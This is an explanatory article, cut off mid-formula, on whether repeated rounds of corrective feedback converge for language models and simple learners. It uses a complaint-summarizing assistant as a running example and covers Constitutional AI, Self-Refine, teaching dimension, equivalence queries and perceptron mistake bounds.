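# Do Repeated Rounds of Corrective Critique Converge on the Intended Behavior?

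## What a correction loop is and what it means for one to converge

A correction loop is a repeated cycle in which a learner produces something, a corrector responds to its faults, and the learner changes. The learner can be a simple algorithm or a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The corrector can be a person, a test suite, another model, or the learner itself when prompted to look for its own mistakes. Each pass through the loop is a round, which ends with a revised output or a revised model. The target is the behavior the corrector wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, a programmer runs a correction loop by pasting failing tests back to a coding assistant until they pass, and a company runs one by retraining its chatbot each month on the answers its customers complained about.

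Learning theorists studied simple versions of the loop long before chatbots existed, and for some versions they can prove how many corrections a learner needs. The evidence on language models is mixed and mostly experimental.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, write one round down compactly. Their corrector is a program with fixed rules, which reads the current draft and reports everything still wrong with it. The model then produces

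next draft ~ π( · | task, current draft, report, history )

where π is the model's revision policy, meaning the odds it gives to each possible next text, and the history holds whatever earlier drafts and reports remain in the conversation. The odds matter because the same correction can lead to different revisions on different runs. The target does not appear in the formula at all. It reaches the model only through the task description and the report, so a requirement that is missing from both has no way in.

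### Where critique-and-revise came from

Two papers did much to popularize the pattern for language models. In the earlier one, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label tens of thousands of harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had written to draw out bad behavior. When one prompt asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then appended a standard request to identify what was harmful in that answer, and the model wrote a critique saying that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. They next asked it to rewrite the answer, and its revision advised against the whole idea. The revision replaces the original answer,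 so the same two steps can be repeated. The team ran four rounds per prompt, each time picking at random one of 16 written principles to guide the critique and the rewrite. They then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The researchers judged that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and that the benefit of later ones was harder to see. They also scored the answers with preference models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which answer people would favor. Harmlessness scores rose with every round while pure helpfulness scores fell, though Bai and colleagues caution that such scores become less trustworthy at the high end. The critiques may not have caused the improvement, since they were often inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, skipping them and asking directly for a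 rewrite made no noticeable difference. A principle drawn at random is also poorly suited to correcting a particular fault. The rounds may mainly have pushed the answers steadily in one direction, which is useful when the first draft is far off in the opposite direction and less useful afterwards.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses revision without training. A single model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it, with a separate prompt for each step. The feedback prompt includes examples of comments that point to a specific phrase or line and propose a concrete change. The revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and comments. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal, or after four iterations at most. Across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), the refined outputs beat the same model's first attempt by about 20 percentage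 points on average. People also preferred ChatGPT's refined output to all of four separate first attempts, so the gain did not come just from having more tries.

For three of the tasks the researchers tracked the score round by round, averaged over the three models:

| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
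| Fitting many required concepts into a sentence | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

Nearly three quarters of the gain on code came in the first round, while sentiment reversal scores rose by about a point each round. Scores for inventing acronyms did not always rise, because a revision could improve one quality and worsen another. On grade-school mathematics, the method gained 0.2 points or less for every model because the feedback was poor. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain grew to more than five points.

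Both papers raised hopes for self-correction. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies the hypothesis behind much of this work, that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it. If that holds, a model can improve on its first drafts without outside help. Bai and colleagues had a larger hope, that a short list of principles could replace large numbers of human labels and let supervision keep up as models improve. The mathematics result was an early warning, and later experiments confirmed that models often fail to correct their own reasoning when no external feedback identifies the mistake.

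### Two loops that share a name

Constitutional AI contains two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop revises an answer without changing the model. The outer loop changes the model, which also changes its answers to prompts that nobody corrected. People call both "learning from feedback", but we can infer little about one from a result about the other. For example, an assistant can fix every summary it is shown and still make the same mistake when it writes a new one later.

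Correction loops can run within a single task or across tasks, and the two kinds differ in whether a change outlives the case that prompted it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes adaptation during a task, aimed at that task, from adaptation between tasks, aimed at future ones. This is different from the distinction between changing text and changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The survey describes a method that updates the weights for a single difficult case and then resets them, which leaves later cases unaffected. Stored text can affect later cases without any change to the weights. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation for its coding assistant, Claude Code, each session starts fresh, and what carries over is a file of the user's instructions and notes that the model writes from the user's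 corrections.

Storing a correction does not guarantee that it takes effect. Anthropic describes its instruction files as context that the model reads, with no enforcement. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 19 test tasks from real cases in which users had corrected coding agents. Six models given the full list of rules satisfied only 55.0% of the checks on average, compared with 31.6% when given no rules. The scope of a correction is also often unclear. "Leave out the order number" might apply to this summary or to every summary from now on, and misjudging the scope means either losing a lasting rule or making a one-time request permanent.

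### Ten rules and three meanings of "converge"

Take an assistant that summarizes customer complaints for a company's support staff. Ten yes-or-no choices fix its behavior:

1. Include the product's name
2. Include the order number
3. Include the customer's name
4. Include the remedy the customer wants
5. Quote the customer's own words
6. Mention earlier complaints from the same customer
7. Put any safety hazard in the first sentence
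8. Keep swear words
9. Stay under 60 words
10. End with a suggested next step for staff

Ten such choices allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different behaviors, and the company wants the one with rules 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 set to yes and the other five set to no. The learner's candidate set, the behaviors it still regards as possible targets, starts with all 1,024. If a manager makes clear that customers' names must never appear, and the learner rules out every behavior that allows them, 512 remain. A counterexample is a complaint on which the assistant's current behavior differs from the target. A given complaint may not be able to serve as a counterexample for every rule. For example, a politely worded letter can't be used to check the setting for swear words.

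Suppose a customer writes in about a kettle whose handle snapped off and scalded her. The corrector is a small program that counts words and looks for the order number. The assistant's first summary is 75 words, and the program reports that it is too long. The assistant returns the same 75 words, the program repeats its report, and the assistant returns the same text again. This loop has converged in the sense that its output has stopped changing, but not in the sense of passing the check. Jiang and colleagues found that many failed runs end this way.

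On another run, the assistant cuts the summary to 52 words and keeps the order number, so the program accepts it and the loop stops. But the summary also includes the customer's name, which the company does not want and the program does not check for. Matching what the company intended is the last meaning of "converge" and the one people care about. It is also the hardest to observe, because the loop's signals cover only what the corrector examines.

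An output that matches the target can also stop matching it in a later round. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, had a small model repair 30 faulty Python functions and forced it to keep revising whether or not the code already worked. When the model received up-to-date test results, 82.0% of its programs were correct after one revision and 67.3% after two. The share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7% over the same two revisions, so the second revision fixed some programs but broke more. An ordinary system might have stopped sooner, so these figures show that an extra round can break working code, but they don't measure how often this happens in deployed systems.

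The same gaps exist when the loop changes the model. The usual sign that such a loop has settled is a flat training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes language models whose loss stabilized during continued fine-tuning while their accuracy on the original task declined. In the complaints example, a retrained assistant could handle a hundred test letters correctly, but if none of them mentioned a hazard, the test would not show how it handles rule 7.

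### Fixed points, cycles and drift

A fixed point is an output or behavior that another round leaves unchanged, whether or not it is right. The 75-word kettle summary is one example. Most of ChatGPT's mathematics answers under Self-Refine, both right and wrong, were in effect fixed points too, because the feedback found no errors to correct.

Exact repetition is a strict standard for prose, and Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) add a looser one in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* They had GPT-5.5 polish 50 research abstracts ten times each. They counted an abstract as having reached an approximate fixed point when, in two consecutive rounds, the edits changed less than 2% of the text and the word count changed by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts met this standard. With the model's randomness set to the minimum, all 50 also reached an exact fixed point, after 2.6 rounds on average. "Converge"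 in the title means that the text stops changing, so they tested separately whether it had improved. Another model, Gemini, compared versions of ten of the abstracts and preferred the final one every time. The evidence that the text settles is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it improves, which rests on one model's judgments of ten abstracts.

A cycle is a sequence of outputs that the loop keeps repeating without settling on one. Accurate corrections can produce a cycle. For example, the program flags a summary for not being under 60 words, and the assistant cuts the sentence containing the order number. The program then flags the missing order number, and the assistant restores the sentence, which brings the summary back to 66 words. Identifying cycles in practice requires a rule for how much repetition counts. Jiang and colleagues call a run a terminal cycle if it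 ends with the same block of two to four drafts twice in a row, such as A, B, A, B, and a terminal fixed point if it ends with three identical drafts. Both labels describe only the rounds they observed, at most eight, and a longer run might still leave the cycle or fixed point.

Cycles also appear without a corrector. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. One sentence called the US Senate filibuster "a safeguard" in round 7, "a protection" in round 8 and "a safeguard" again in round 9, and the rest of its wording alternated too. Repeatedly polishing a text produced the same two-round cycle. Their summary score measures how closely each version resembles the one two rounds before, so by itself it can't distinguish a cycle from a fixed point, because a text that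 stopped changing would also get a perfect score. Their round-by-round comparison is better evidence because it shows that odd-numbered versions resemble one another, as do even-numbered versions, and that the two groups differ.

Drift is movement over several rounds away from requirements that were stated or met earlier. Suppose the kettle summary correctly opens with the scalding. A round spent on tone moves the scalding to the second sentence, a round spent on length turns it into "a fault with the handle", and by round six the injury is gone. No single revision looks alarming next to the one before it. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes local drift, measured against the previous version, from global drift, measured against the starting point. A loop can have little local drift and a lot of global drift. But both measure similarity in meaning,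 and moving away from a bad first draft is not a fault. To tell drift from progress, someone has to keep the list of requirements and check the latest version against all of it, including the items that passed several rounds ago.

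## Estimating the number of corrections when the possible behaviors can be listed

If someone can list every behavior the company might want, a learner can use each correction to cross candidates off the list. The number of corrections needed then depends on how many candidates each correction removes. For small problems such as the ten-rule assistant, learning theory gives specific numbers. The total also depends heavily on who picks the cases, since a corrector who never says anything false can still make the process hundreds of times longer by picking them badly.

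### The fewest examples that single out a target

The fewest corrections are needed when the teacher knows the target and chooses the examples. Suppose the complaints assistant must also forward to a manager every complaint about a purchase at or above some threshold, which could be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. If the company wants a threshold of $300, two examples are enough. One is a complaint about a $299 purchase, which the assistant should not forward, and the other is a complaint about a $300 purchase, which it should. The first rules out every threshold up to and including $299, and the second rules out every threshold of $301 or more. A threshold at either end of the range needs only one example. For a threshold of $1, for instance, the teacher only has to show that a complaint about a $1 purchase goes to the manager.

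Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this count into a general measure. A teaching set for a target is a set of labeled examples that fits the target and no other candidate. The teaching dimension of a class C of candidates is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever target needs the most examples:

TD(C) = max over targets c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c)

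For the thresholds, a teacher needs two examples, however long the range. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares this with other ways of locating a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. A learner given random examples would need about 1,000. A learner that chose its own questions could repeatedly halve the range and would need about 10, while a teacher would still need two examples.

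The definition requires a teaching set to work on any learner whose behavior fits the examples it has seen. Without that requirement, the teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing on a code, such as "if I show you a $300 purchase, the threshold is 300", and one example would always be enough.

Some very simple classes take many examples to teach. Suppose the company has a list of 1,023 words and bans either none of them or exactly one from summaries. That makes 1,024 candidates again. If there is a banned word, one example of it is enough. If there is none, each example of an acceptable word eliminates only the candidate that bans that word, so the teacher has to go through all 1,023. Goldman and Kearns use a class with this structure to show that the teaching dimension can reach the number of candidates minus one, which is the most it can be for any class. They also prove that whenever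 a class is this hard to teach, removing a single candidate brings the teaching dimension down to 1. Here that candidate is the one that bans no words. A rule without exceptions is hard to establish by example if the learner thinks there might be a single exception.

For the ten-rule assistant, the teaching dimension is 10 if each example reveals the setting of only one rule, because a behavior that differs from the target only in a rule not shown would still fit the examples. Sample summaries that each show several settings would reduce the number of examples needed. But finding the smallest set of examples is hard. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to minimum set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. No known method solves that problem quickly on every large instance.

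### Proposing a behavior and receiving a counterexample

A teaching set does not depend on the learner's current behavior, whereas a corrector in a loop responds to what the learner has already produced. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gave the standard model of this. The learner proposes a complete behavior, and the corrector either accepts it or returns a counterexample. Angluin called the proposal an equivalence query because the learner is asking whether the proposed behavior is equivalent to the target. In one of the paper's examples, a learner trying to work out which poker hands beat which proposes that the first hand wins exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value. The corrector can refute this with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks, or with a winning hand that contains no such cards.

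On the banned-word class, this protocol is far cheaper than teaching. The learner opens by proposing that no word is off limits. If that is right, the corrector accepts and the loop is over. If it is wrong, the only possible counterexample is the banned word itself. A single response settles what could take a teacher 1,023 examples, because accepting a proposal vouches for every case at once. (Whether a real corrector is in a position to vouch for every case is another matter, taken up below.)

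A small change to the class makes the loop very slow. Suppose the company bans exactly one of 1,024 words, so "no word is off limits" is no longer a candidate, and the learner may propose only candidates. If the learner guesses "guarantee" when the banned word is "lawsuit", the corrector can return either "guarantee", which the learner wrongly avoids, or "lawsuit", which it wrongly uses, as a counterexample. If the corrector always returns the word just guessed, each round removes only one candidate. Angluin shows that such a corrector can force n − 1 rounds on a class of n single-item concepts, or 1,023 rounds here. The corrector never lies, and it doesn't have to choose the banned word in advance, as long as its responses so far leave at least one candidate.

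The same loop needs about two corrections on average if the choice between the two counterexamples is random, whether the list has a thousand words or a million. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* that a wrong guess always disagrees with the target in exactly two cases, so a uniformly random counterexample reveals the target half the time.

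Another way to reduce the number of corrections is to let the learner propose behaviors that are not candidates. Angluin describes a majority vote, in which the learner answers each case the way more than half of the remaining candidates would. Each counterexample is a case the majority got wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the candidates. With N candidates the learner needs at most log₂ N corrections, or 10 for a list of 1,024. For the banned words it needs only one. Nearly all candidates permit any given word, so the learner proposes that no word is banned, and the first counterexample identifies the right candidate.

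A majority vote may produce a result that doesn't make sense as a behavior. Braverman and colleagues give the example of a learner that ranks items by deciding each pair by majority among the remaining rankings. It can end up placing A above B, B above C and C above A, which no user would accept as a ranking. They also argue that restricting the learner to candidates fits common practice, where an update changes the parameters of a fixed architecture and so can only produce behaviors that the architecture allows.

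### Choosing a proposal that halves the candidates

Many corrections change something other than a case's label. A manager might say that two items are in the wrong order, or that two groups of complaints belong together. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) handles all of these with one graph. Each candidate is a point, and an edge runs from s to s′ if the corrector may respond to the proposal s by suggesting s′. Each edge has a length. The graph is suitable if, whenever the learner proposes s, every correct response lies on a shortest path from s to the target. This condition tests whether the graph properly describes the possible corrections, and the corrector doesn't have to know about the graph.

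The learner then proposes a median, which is a behavior whose total distance to all remaining candidates is as small as possible. The proof that this halves the candidate set is short. Call the median m, and suppose the corrector responds with its neighbor s′, along an edge of length w. Let A be the number of remaining candidates that are consistent with this response, in the sense that s′ lies on a shortest path from m to them, and let B be the number that are not. Moving from m to s′ brings each of the A candidates closer by exactly w. It takes each of the B candidates farther away by at most w, since one could always walk back along the edge. So

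total distance from s′ ≤ total distance from m − w(A − B)

The median already has the smallest possible total, so the total from s′ cannot be lower, and A cannot exceed B. Only the A candidates survive the correction, and they make up at most half. Starting from N candidates, the learner reaches the target after at most log₂ N corrections. (The argument needs two-way edges. If the way back is longer than the way out, a correction can leave more than half of the candidates standing.)

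For the ten-rule assistant, the graph is a ten-dimensional cube with 1,024 corners. The distance between two behaviors is the number of rules on which they differ, and a correction moves along one edge by flipping one rule. At first every corner is equally good as a median, so suppose the assistant proposes "no" for all ten rules. The manager points out that the product's name is missing, which settles rule 1 and leaves 512 candidates. Four more corrections, about the order number, the remedy, the safety hazard and the length, reduce the candidates to 256, 128, 64 and then 32. After these five corrections, the sixth proposal matches the target, and the manager's acceptance eliminates the other 31 candidates. If all ten settings had been wrong at first, the assistant would have needed ten corrections, the maximum the formula gives.

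The median method's advantage appears in ranking but not in the example of ten independent rules, where any learner that remembers its corrections would do as well. Suppose the company also wants ten types of complaint listed in order of urgency, and each correction from the manager only points out two neighboring items in the wrong order. The obvious response is to swap only those two, which can take as many as 45 rounds. The median method needs at most 21 corrections to find the right order among 3,628,800 possibilities, because each correction also gives the learner information about orders it has not tried. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this growth rate by more than a constant factor.

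Some reasonable-looking corrections violate the shortest-path condition. If the manager may point to any two items in the wrong order, however far apart, without implying anything about the items between them, then no graph with two-way edges satisfies the condition. Such corrections can still be useful outside this framework, since a different algorithm learns the order from them in a similar number of rounds when every correction is right.

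The median may also lie outside the list of candidates, as "no word is off limits" did, and the list may be too long to search. Fifty yes-or-no rules would need at most 50 corrections, but they allow more than a quadrillion behaviors. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe show that in many cases the learner doesn't have to search the whole list. If it can draw remaining candidates more or less at random, it can estimate from a sample which proposal comes close to halving the set. There is a fast way to draw such samples for rankings when the corrections are accurate.

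### Allowing for wrong corrections

A learner that crosses out candidates can't recover from a false correction, because it may have crossed out the target. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe instead give each candidate a weight. They assume each response is correct with probability p, which must be above one half, and may otherwise be as misleading as possible. After each response, the learner multiplies the weight of every candidate consistent with it by p and the weight of every other candidate by 1 − p. It then proposes a weighted median. A false correction lowers the target's weight, but over many rounds true corrections outnumber false ones, and the target's share of the total weight grows.

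For large N, the expected number of rounds is at most about

log₂ N / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy of a response, a measure of how uncertain the learner must be about whether to believe it. Picking one behavior out of N takes log₂ N bits of information. A reliable response that halves the candidates supplies one bit, and an unreliable one supplies only 1 − H(p). For 1,024 candidates, rounded up:

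| Probability that a response is correct | Rounds (leading term) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 345 |

A corrector who is wrong one time in ten roughly doubles the number of corrections needed, and one who is wrong four times in ten multiplies it by more than thirty. An unreliable corrector is therefore a much more serious problem than a long list of rules, since going from ten rules to twenty only doubles the leading term.

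These figures are too low to use as estimates for a small problem. The full bound has other terms that are relatively small only when N is large, and 1,024 is not large enough. Before finishing, the algorithm proposes each surviving candidate repeatedly and checks that the corrector accepts it at least half the time. If the learner is allowed to fail 5% of the time and only one candidate is left, the formula for this step gives 15 repetitions at p = 0.9 and 231 at p = 0.6.

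The bound also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely whatever the learner proposes. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe note that some errors may be more likely than others. For example, a user may accept a ranking without having looked at the items far down the list. A fixed misunderstanding is worse. If the manager mistakenly believes that summaries should contain customers' names, asking again will produce the same wrong answer every time and make the learner increasingly confident in it.

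### Measuring a class by its mistake tree

The logarithm of the number of candidates is a crude measure of difficulty. The class in which the company bans exactly one of 1,024 words has as many members as the class of thresholds, yet a random counterexample soon settles it. The Littlestone dimension, named after the computer scientist Nick Littlestone, captures the difference. It uses a mistake tree, in which each branching point is a case with two possible answers and every path from top to bottom must match some candidate. Here is one for four thresholds:

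```
Forward a $2 purchase?
├── yes: forward a $1 purchase?
│        ├── yes: threshold 1
│        └── no:  threshold 2
└── no:  forward a $3 purchase?
         ├── yes: threshold 3
         └── no:  threshold 4
```

The Littlestone dimension, d, is the depth of the deepest full binary tree of questions in which every path of answers fits some behavior in the class. For these four thresholds d is 2, and for 1,024 thresholds it is 10. For the banned words d is 1, however long the list. Once the answer for any word is "banned", only one candidate remains, so no further question has two possible answers.

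The four classes discussed so far all have 1,024 members, and they rank differently depending on what one counts:

| Class | Teaching dimension | Littlestone dimension | Corrections needed, worst-case counterexamples, proposing only candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent rules | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dollar thresholds | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| At most one banned word | 1,023 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one banned word | 1 | 1 | 1,023 |

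When the learner may propose anything, the Littlestone dimension alone determines how many rounds a worst-case corrector can force. The bottom row shows that it is not enough when the learner may propose only candidates. According to *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019), the worst case then also depends on the strong consistency dimension. This is roughly the number of a proposal's answers that someone would have to inspect to be sure that no candidate gives all of those answers. It is large for "exactly one banned word" because the proposal that no word is banned could still match a candidate until someone has checked every word on the list.

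Braverman and colleagues remove the dependence on this further quantity by ruling out the most obstructive correctors. They call a way of choosing counterexamples symmetric if swapping the proposal and the target would not change which case it picks, or the odds of picking each case. Choosing at random among the disagreements is symmetric, and so is running a test suite in a fixed order and reporting the first case on which the proposal and the target differ. The corrector who always returned the word that the learner had just guessed was not symmetric, because that choice depends on which behavior is the proposal. A reviewer who notices things that shouldn't be in a summary but overlooks things that are missing is not symmetric either, and I suspect most human reviewers have that habit.

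With a symmetric corrector, a finite class and counterexamples that come with the right answer, they prove that the learner needs at most a constant times d corrections on average, and that for every class some symmetric corrector forces this average to grow in proportion to d. The learner picks its proposals partly at random and only from the candidates.

The proof uses mistake trees to show that when the proposal and the target give different answers on a case, at most one of those answers can leave the dimension at d. If the candidates that agree with the proposal and those that agree with the target both had dimension d, putting the case on top of their two trees would make a tree of depth d + 1, which is impossible. If the learner draws its proposal from the same distribution the corrector uses to draw the target, either behavior is equally likely to be in either role, so the target's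 answer lowers the dimension at least half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that the learner can randomize its proposals to achieve this against every target, without knowing how the corrector chose. Each drop in dimension takes at most two rounds on average, and after d drops only the target is left.

For the ten-rule assistant, this adds nothing because d is 10 and simple halving already gives 10. It helps in classes like the banned words, where d is far below log₂ N and the learner has to propose real candidates.

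When there are more than two possible answers, the number of corrections rises if the user flags an error without giving the right answer. With only two, "wrong" implies the other one. Suppose the assistant sends each complaint to one of k departments. "This should have gone to billing" gives the right answer, while "wrong department" leaves k − 1 possibilities. Braverman and colleagues prove that with only the second kind of feedback, the number of rounds is at most of order d k log k, so doubling the number of departments more than doubles the bound. Their learner tracks every possible set of right answers to the flagged cases and shifts weight among them as more flags arrive. For some classes no learner can beat this rate, but which classes are easier is an open question. The comparison covers only labels, and a correction in words can convey more than either kind of feedback.

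### Correcting a sample instead of the whole behavior

Everything so far assumes that the corrector can inspect a complete behavior and find a fault if there is one. For the complaints assistant, that would mean knowing how it would summarize every letter a customer might send. Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, object to equivalence queries for this reason and propose a more realistic protocol. In each round, the expert sees the learner's output on a randomly chosen batch of c items. If all of them are right, the expert accepts the batch. Otherwise the expert corrects any one of the mistakes, and the learner moves to some candidate that fits all the feedback so far.

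How much the assistant learns from a correction depends heavily on which mistake the expert chooses to fix. Suppose the company wants every complaint forwarded, but the assistant forwards only those about purchases of $1,000 or more. The batch contains missed complaints about purchases of $15, $400 and $990. A manager will naturally want to fix the $990 one, because it is the most embarrassing, but that correction shows only that the threshold is at most $990. Correcting the $15 complaint would rule out nearly every wrong threshold. In Dasgupta and Luby's version of this example, fixing the biggest mistake is the least informative policy and fixing the smallest is the most informative. Depending on the policy, a round can speed up or slow down learning by a factor of up to c compared with feedback on randomly chosen items.

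Their main theorem limits how bad this can get. Whatever policy the expert follows, with probability at least 1 − δ the learner finds a behavior that makes a mistake on at most a fraction ε of batches, within a number of rounds of order

(c / ε) · log(N / δ)

For the 1,024 behaviors of the ten-rule assistant, with batches of five summaries, a fault allowed in one batch out of ten, and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem with its constants filled in guarantees success within just under 2,000 rounds. When the manager could inspect everything, ten corrections were enough. The manager still makes at most ten corrections, because each one settles at least one rule that the assistant had wrong. In most rounds, the manager sees a batch without a fault and has to wait for a letter that happens to test a rule the assistant still has wrong. The 2,000 is a worst-case bound, and a typical run should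 be much shorter. But Dasgupta and Luby prove that the dependence on c / ε is unavoidable for certain classes, so rare faults do make the loop longer even when each one is easy to correct.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The guarantee of order d requires a finite list of candidates. Braverman and colleagues show why with an example in which each concept contains a single whole number and the corrector picks counterexamples at random, choosing small numbers far more often than large ones. If the target is a very large number, the counterexample is almost always the learner's own wrong guess, and the process is as slow as with an obstructive corrector. The Littlestone dimension is still 1, yet no fixed number of rounds is enough for every target. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) recovers a bound close to order d for infinite lists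 that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, by also drawing the target at random and averaging over targets. This average is reassuring about typical targets but guarantees little about an unusual one.

The target also has to be on the list. Suppose the company wants swear words kept when they are part of a quotation and removed otherwise, but rule 8 allows only "keep" or "remove". A correction about a quoted swear word eliminates every candidate that removes them, a later correction about an unquoted one eliminates every candidate that keeps them, and no candidates are left. A learner that obeyed only the latest correction would switch back and forth for as long as the manager kept sending both kinds of letter. Every correction would be accurate, and the fault would be in the list of rules.

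The symmetry assumption fails whenever the corrector's attention is one-sided, and the number of corrections needed can then rise from two to 1,023. Braverman and colleagues also assume, in their main result, that the learner knows how the corrector picks counterexamples and uses this to work out its proposals. They list relaxing this assumption as future work.

### How far a language model is from this learner

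Braverman and colleagues motivate their model partly with language models that developers revise after users flag bad responses. In both cases, feedback arrives only about the behavior that the learner currently shows, but the learners are very different. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron*, identify two assumptions behind a learner that keeps a candidate set, namely that it treats equally all the candidates that fit the evidence and that at least one candidate fits all of it. Many modern learners satisfy neither assumption. They pick one behavior by minimizing a measure of error, which builds in a preference among the behaviors that fit, and they still produce a behavior when the evidence is contradictory.

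Such preferences can make teaching easier. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, consider a threshold that can fall anywhere on a continuous line. No finite set of examples singles it out for a learner with a candidate set, because there are always more thresholds between the two closest examples. A support vector machine, a standard method that puts the boundary midway between the nearest examples on either side, learns it from two. But preferences can also make a true example misleading. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that fits a straight line through the origin while pulling its slope towards zero. If the teacher shows it a point exactly on the right line, it settles on a slope that is too shallow, so the teacher has to exaggerate the example to compensate. To do that well, the teacher must know how strong the pull is.

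Nobody can list all of a language model's possible behaviors, and nothing ensures that the model rules out the ones the corrector rejects. Its next draft is drawn at random, so it can repeat a rejected behavior, as with the unchanged 75-word kettle summary. The noise bound doesn't cover this problem. It allows for a corrector who is sometimes wrong but assumes a learner that takes every response into account, and the models in the TellOnce tests often broke rules they had been given.

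Unlike a learner that starts from 1,024 equally likely candidates, a language model already has a good idea of what complaint summaries look like. If that idea matches the company's wishes on eight of the ten rules, two corrections could be enough. A language model could therefore need fewer or more corrections than the counts in the table.

They are still useful for diagnosis. With ten independent yes-or-no rules, each accurate correction concerns a rule the assistant has wrong, and an assistant that keeps its corrections can be wrong about each rule only once. If the manager has to make an eleventh correction, at least one rule has come up twice. Either the assistant lost an earlier correction, or one of the manager's corrections was mistaken, or the behavior the company wants was never among the 1,024 possibilities. An eleventh correction of the same kind won't fix any of these problems,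 so it is worth identifying the cause before continuing.

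## Estimating the number of corrections for a learner that adjusts a little each time

Training a language model on a correction shifts its parameters slightly without ruling out any candidate behaviors, so counts based on halving a candidate set don't apply. The model may still get the corrected case wrong afterward. Some guarantees hold for simple learners that adjust this way, but they depend on how clearly the target separates one answer from another and on whether the learner can represent the target.

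### The perceptron

The simplest such learner is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. It describes each case by a list of numbers x and keeps one weight for each number. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x, then answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. Write y = +1 when the right answer is "yes" and y = −1 when it is "no". After a mistake, or a score of exactly zero, the perceptron updates its weights:

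w ← w + yx

After a right answer it changes nothing.

Suppose the complaints assistant has to pass to a manager every letter that mentions an injury or a lawyer. Each letter becomes three numbers. The first is always 1, the second is +1 if the letter mentions an injury and −1 if not, and the third does the same for a lawyer. The weights start at (0, 0, 0), and the assistant goes through the four kinds of letter in a fixed order:

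| Letter mentions | Right answer | Score | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | 0 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| Injury only | yes | −1 | (0, 2, 0) |
| Lawyer only | yes | −2 | (1, 1, 1) |
| Both | yes | 3 | (1, 1, 1) |
| Neither | no | −1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| Injury only | yes | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| Lawyer only | yes | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |

Three corrections are enough. The second lowered the score of the lawyer-only letter from −1 to −2, which made that case worse, and the third corrected it.

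Suppose some setting of the weights u, scaled to length 1, puts every score on the correct side of zero by at least a positive amount γ, called the margin. Let R be the length of the longest x. Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² corrections, however many cases it sees and in whatever order.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof, which compares two measurements of the weights after M corrections. Each correction adds y(u·x) to w·u, and this is at least γ, so w·u is at least Mγ. The length of w grows more slowly:

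‖w + yx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖²

The middle term is never positive, because the perceptron updates only when its score is zero or has the wrong sign. Each correction therefore adds at most R² to the squared length of w, so ‖w‖ is at most R√M after M corrections. Since u has length 1, w·u can't exceed ‖w‖. So Mγ ≤ R√M, and M ≤ (R/γ)².

In the example, every x has length √3, and the best u is (1, 1, 1)/√3, with a margin of 1/√3, so the bound is 9 corrections. The run needed 3.

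The number of weights does not appear in the bound. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) relies on this fact to learn with a very long list of inputs. Halving the margin, however, quadruples the bound. According to Zhu and colleagues, perceptron-type learners also have much better guarantees when cases far from the boundary come before borderline ones. Nobody knows the margin of a real assistant's task in advance, so the bound is more useful for explaining why a loop is long than for predicting its length.

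A learner of this kind can also recover from a false correction. Mohri and Rostamizadeh show that the number of corrections is at most

(R/γ + √L)²

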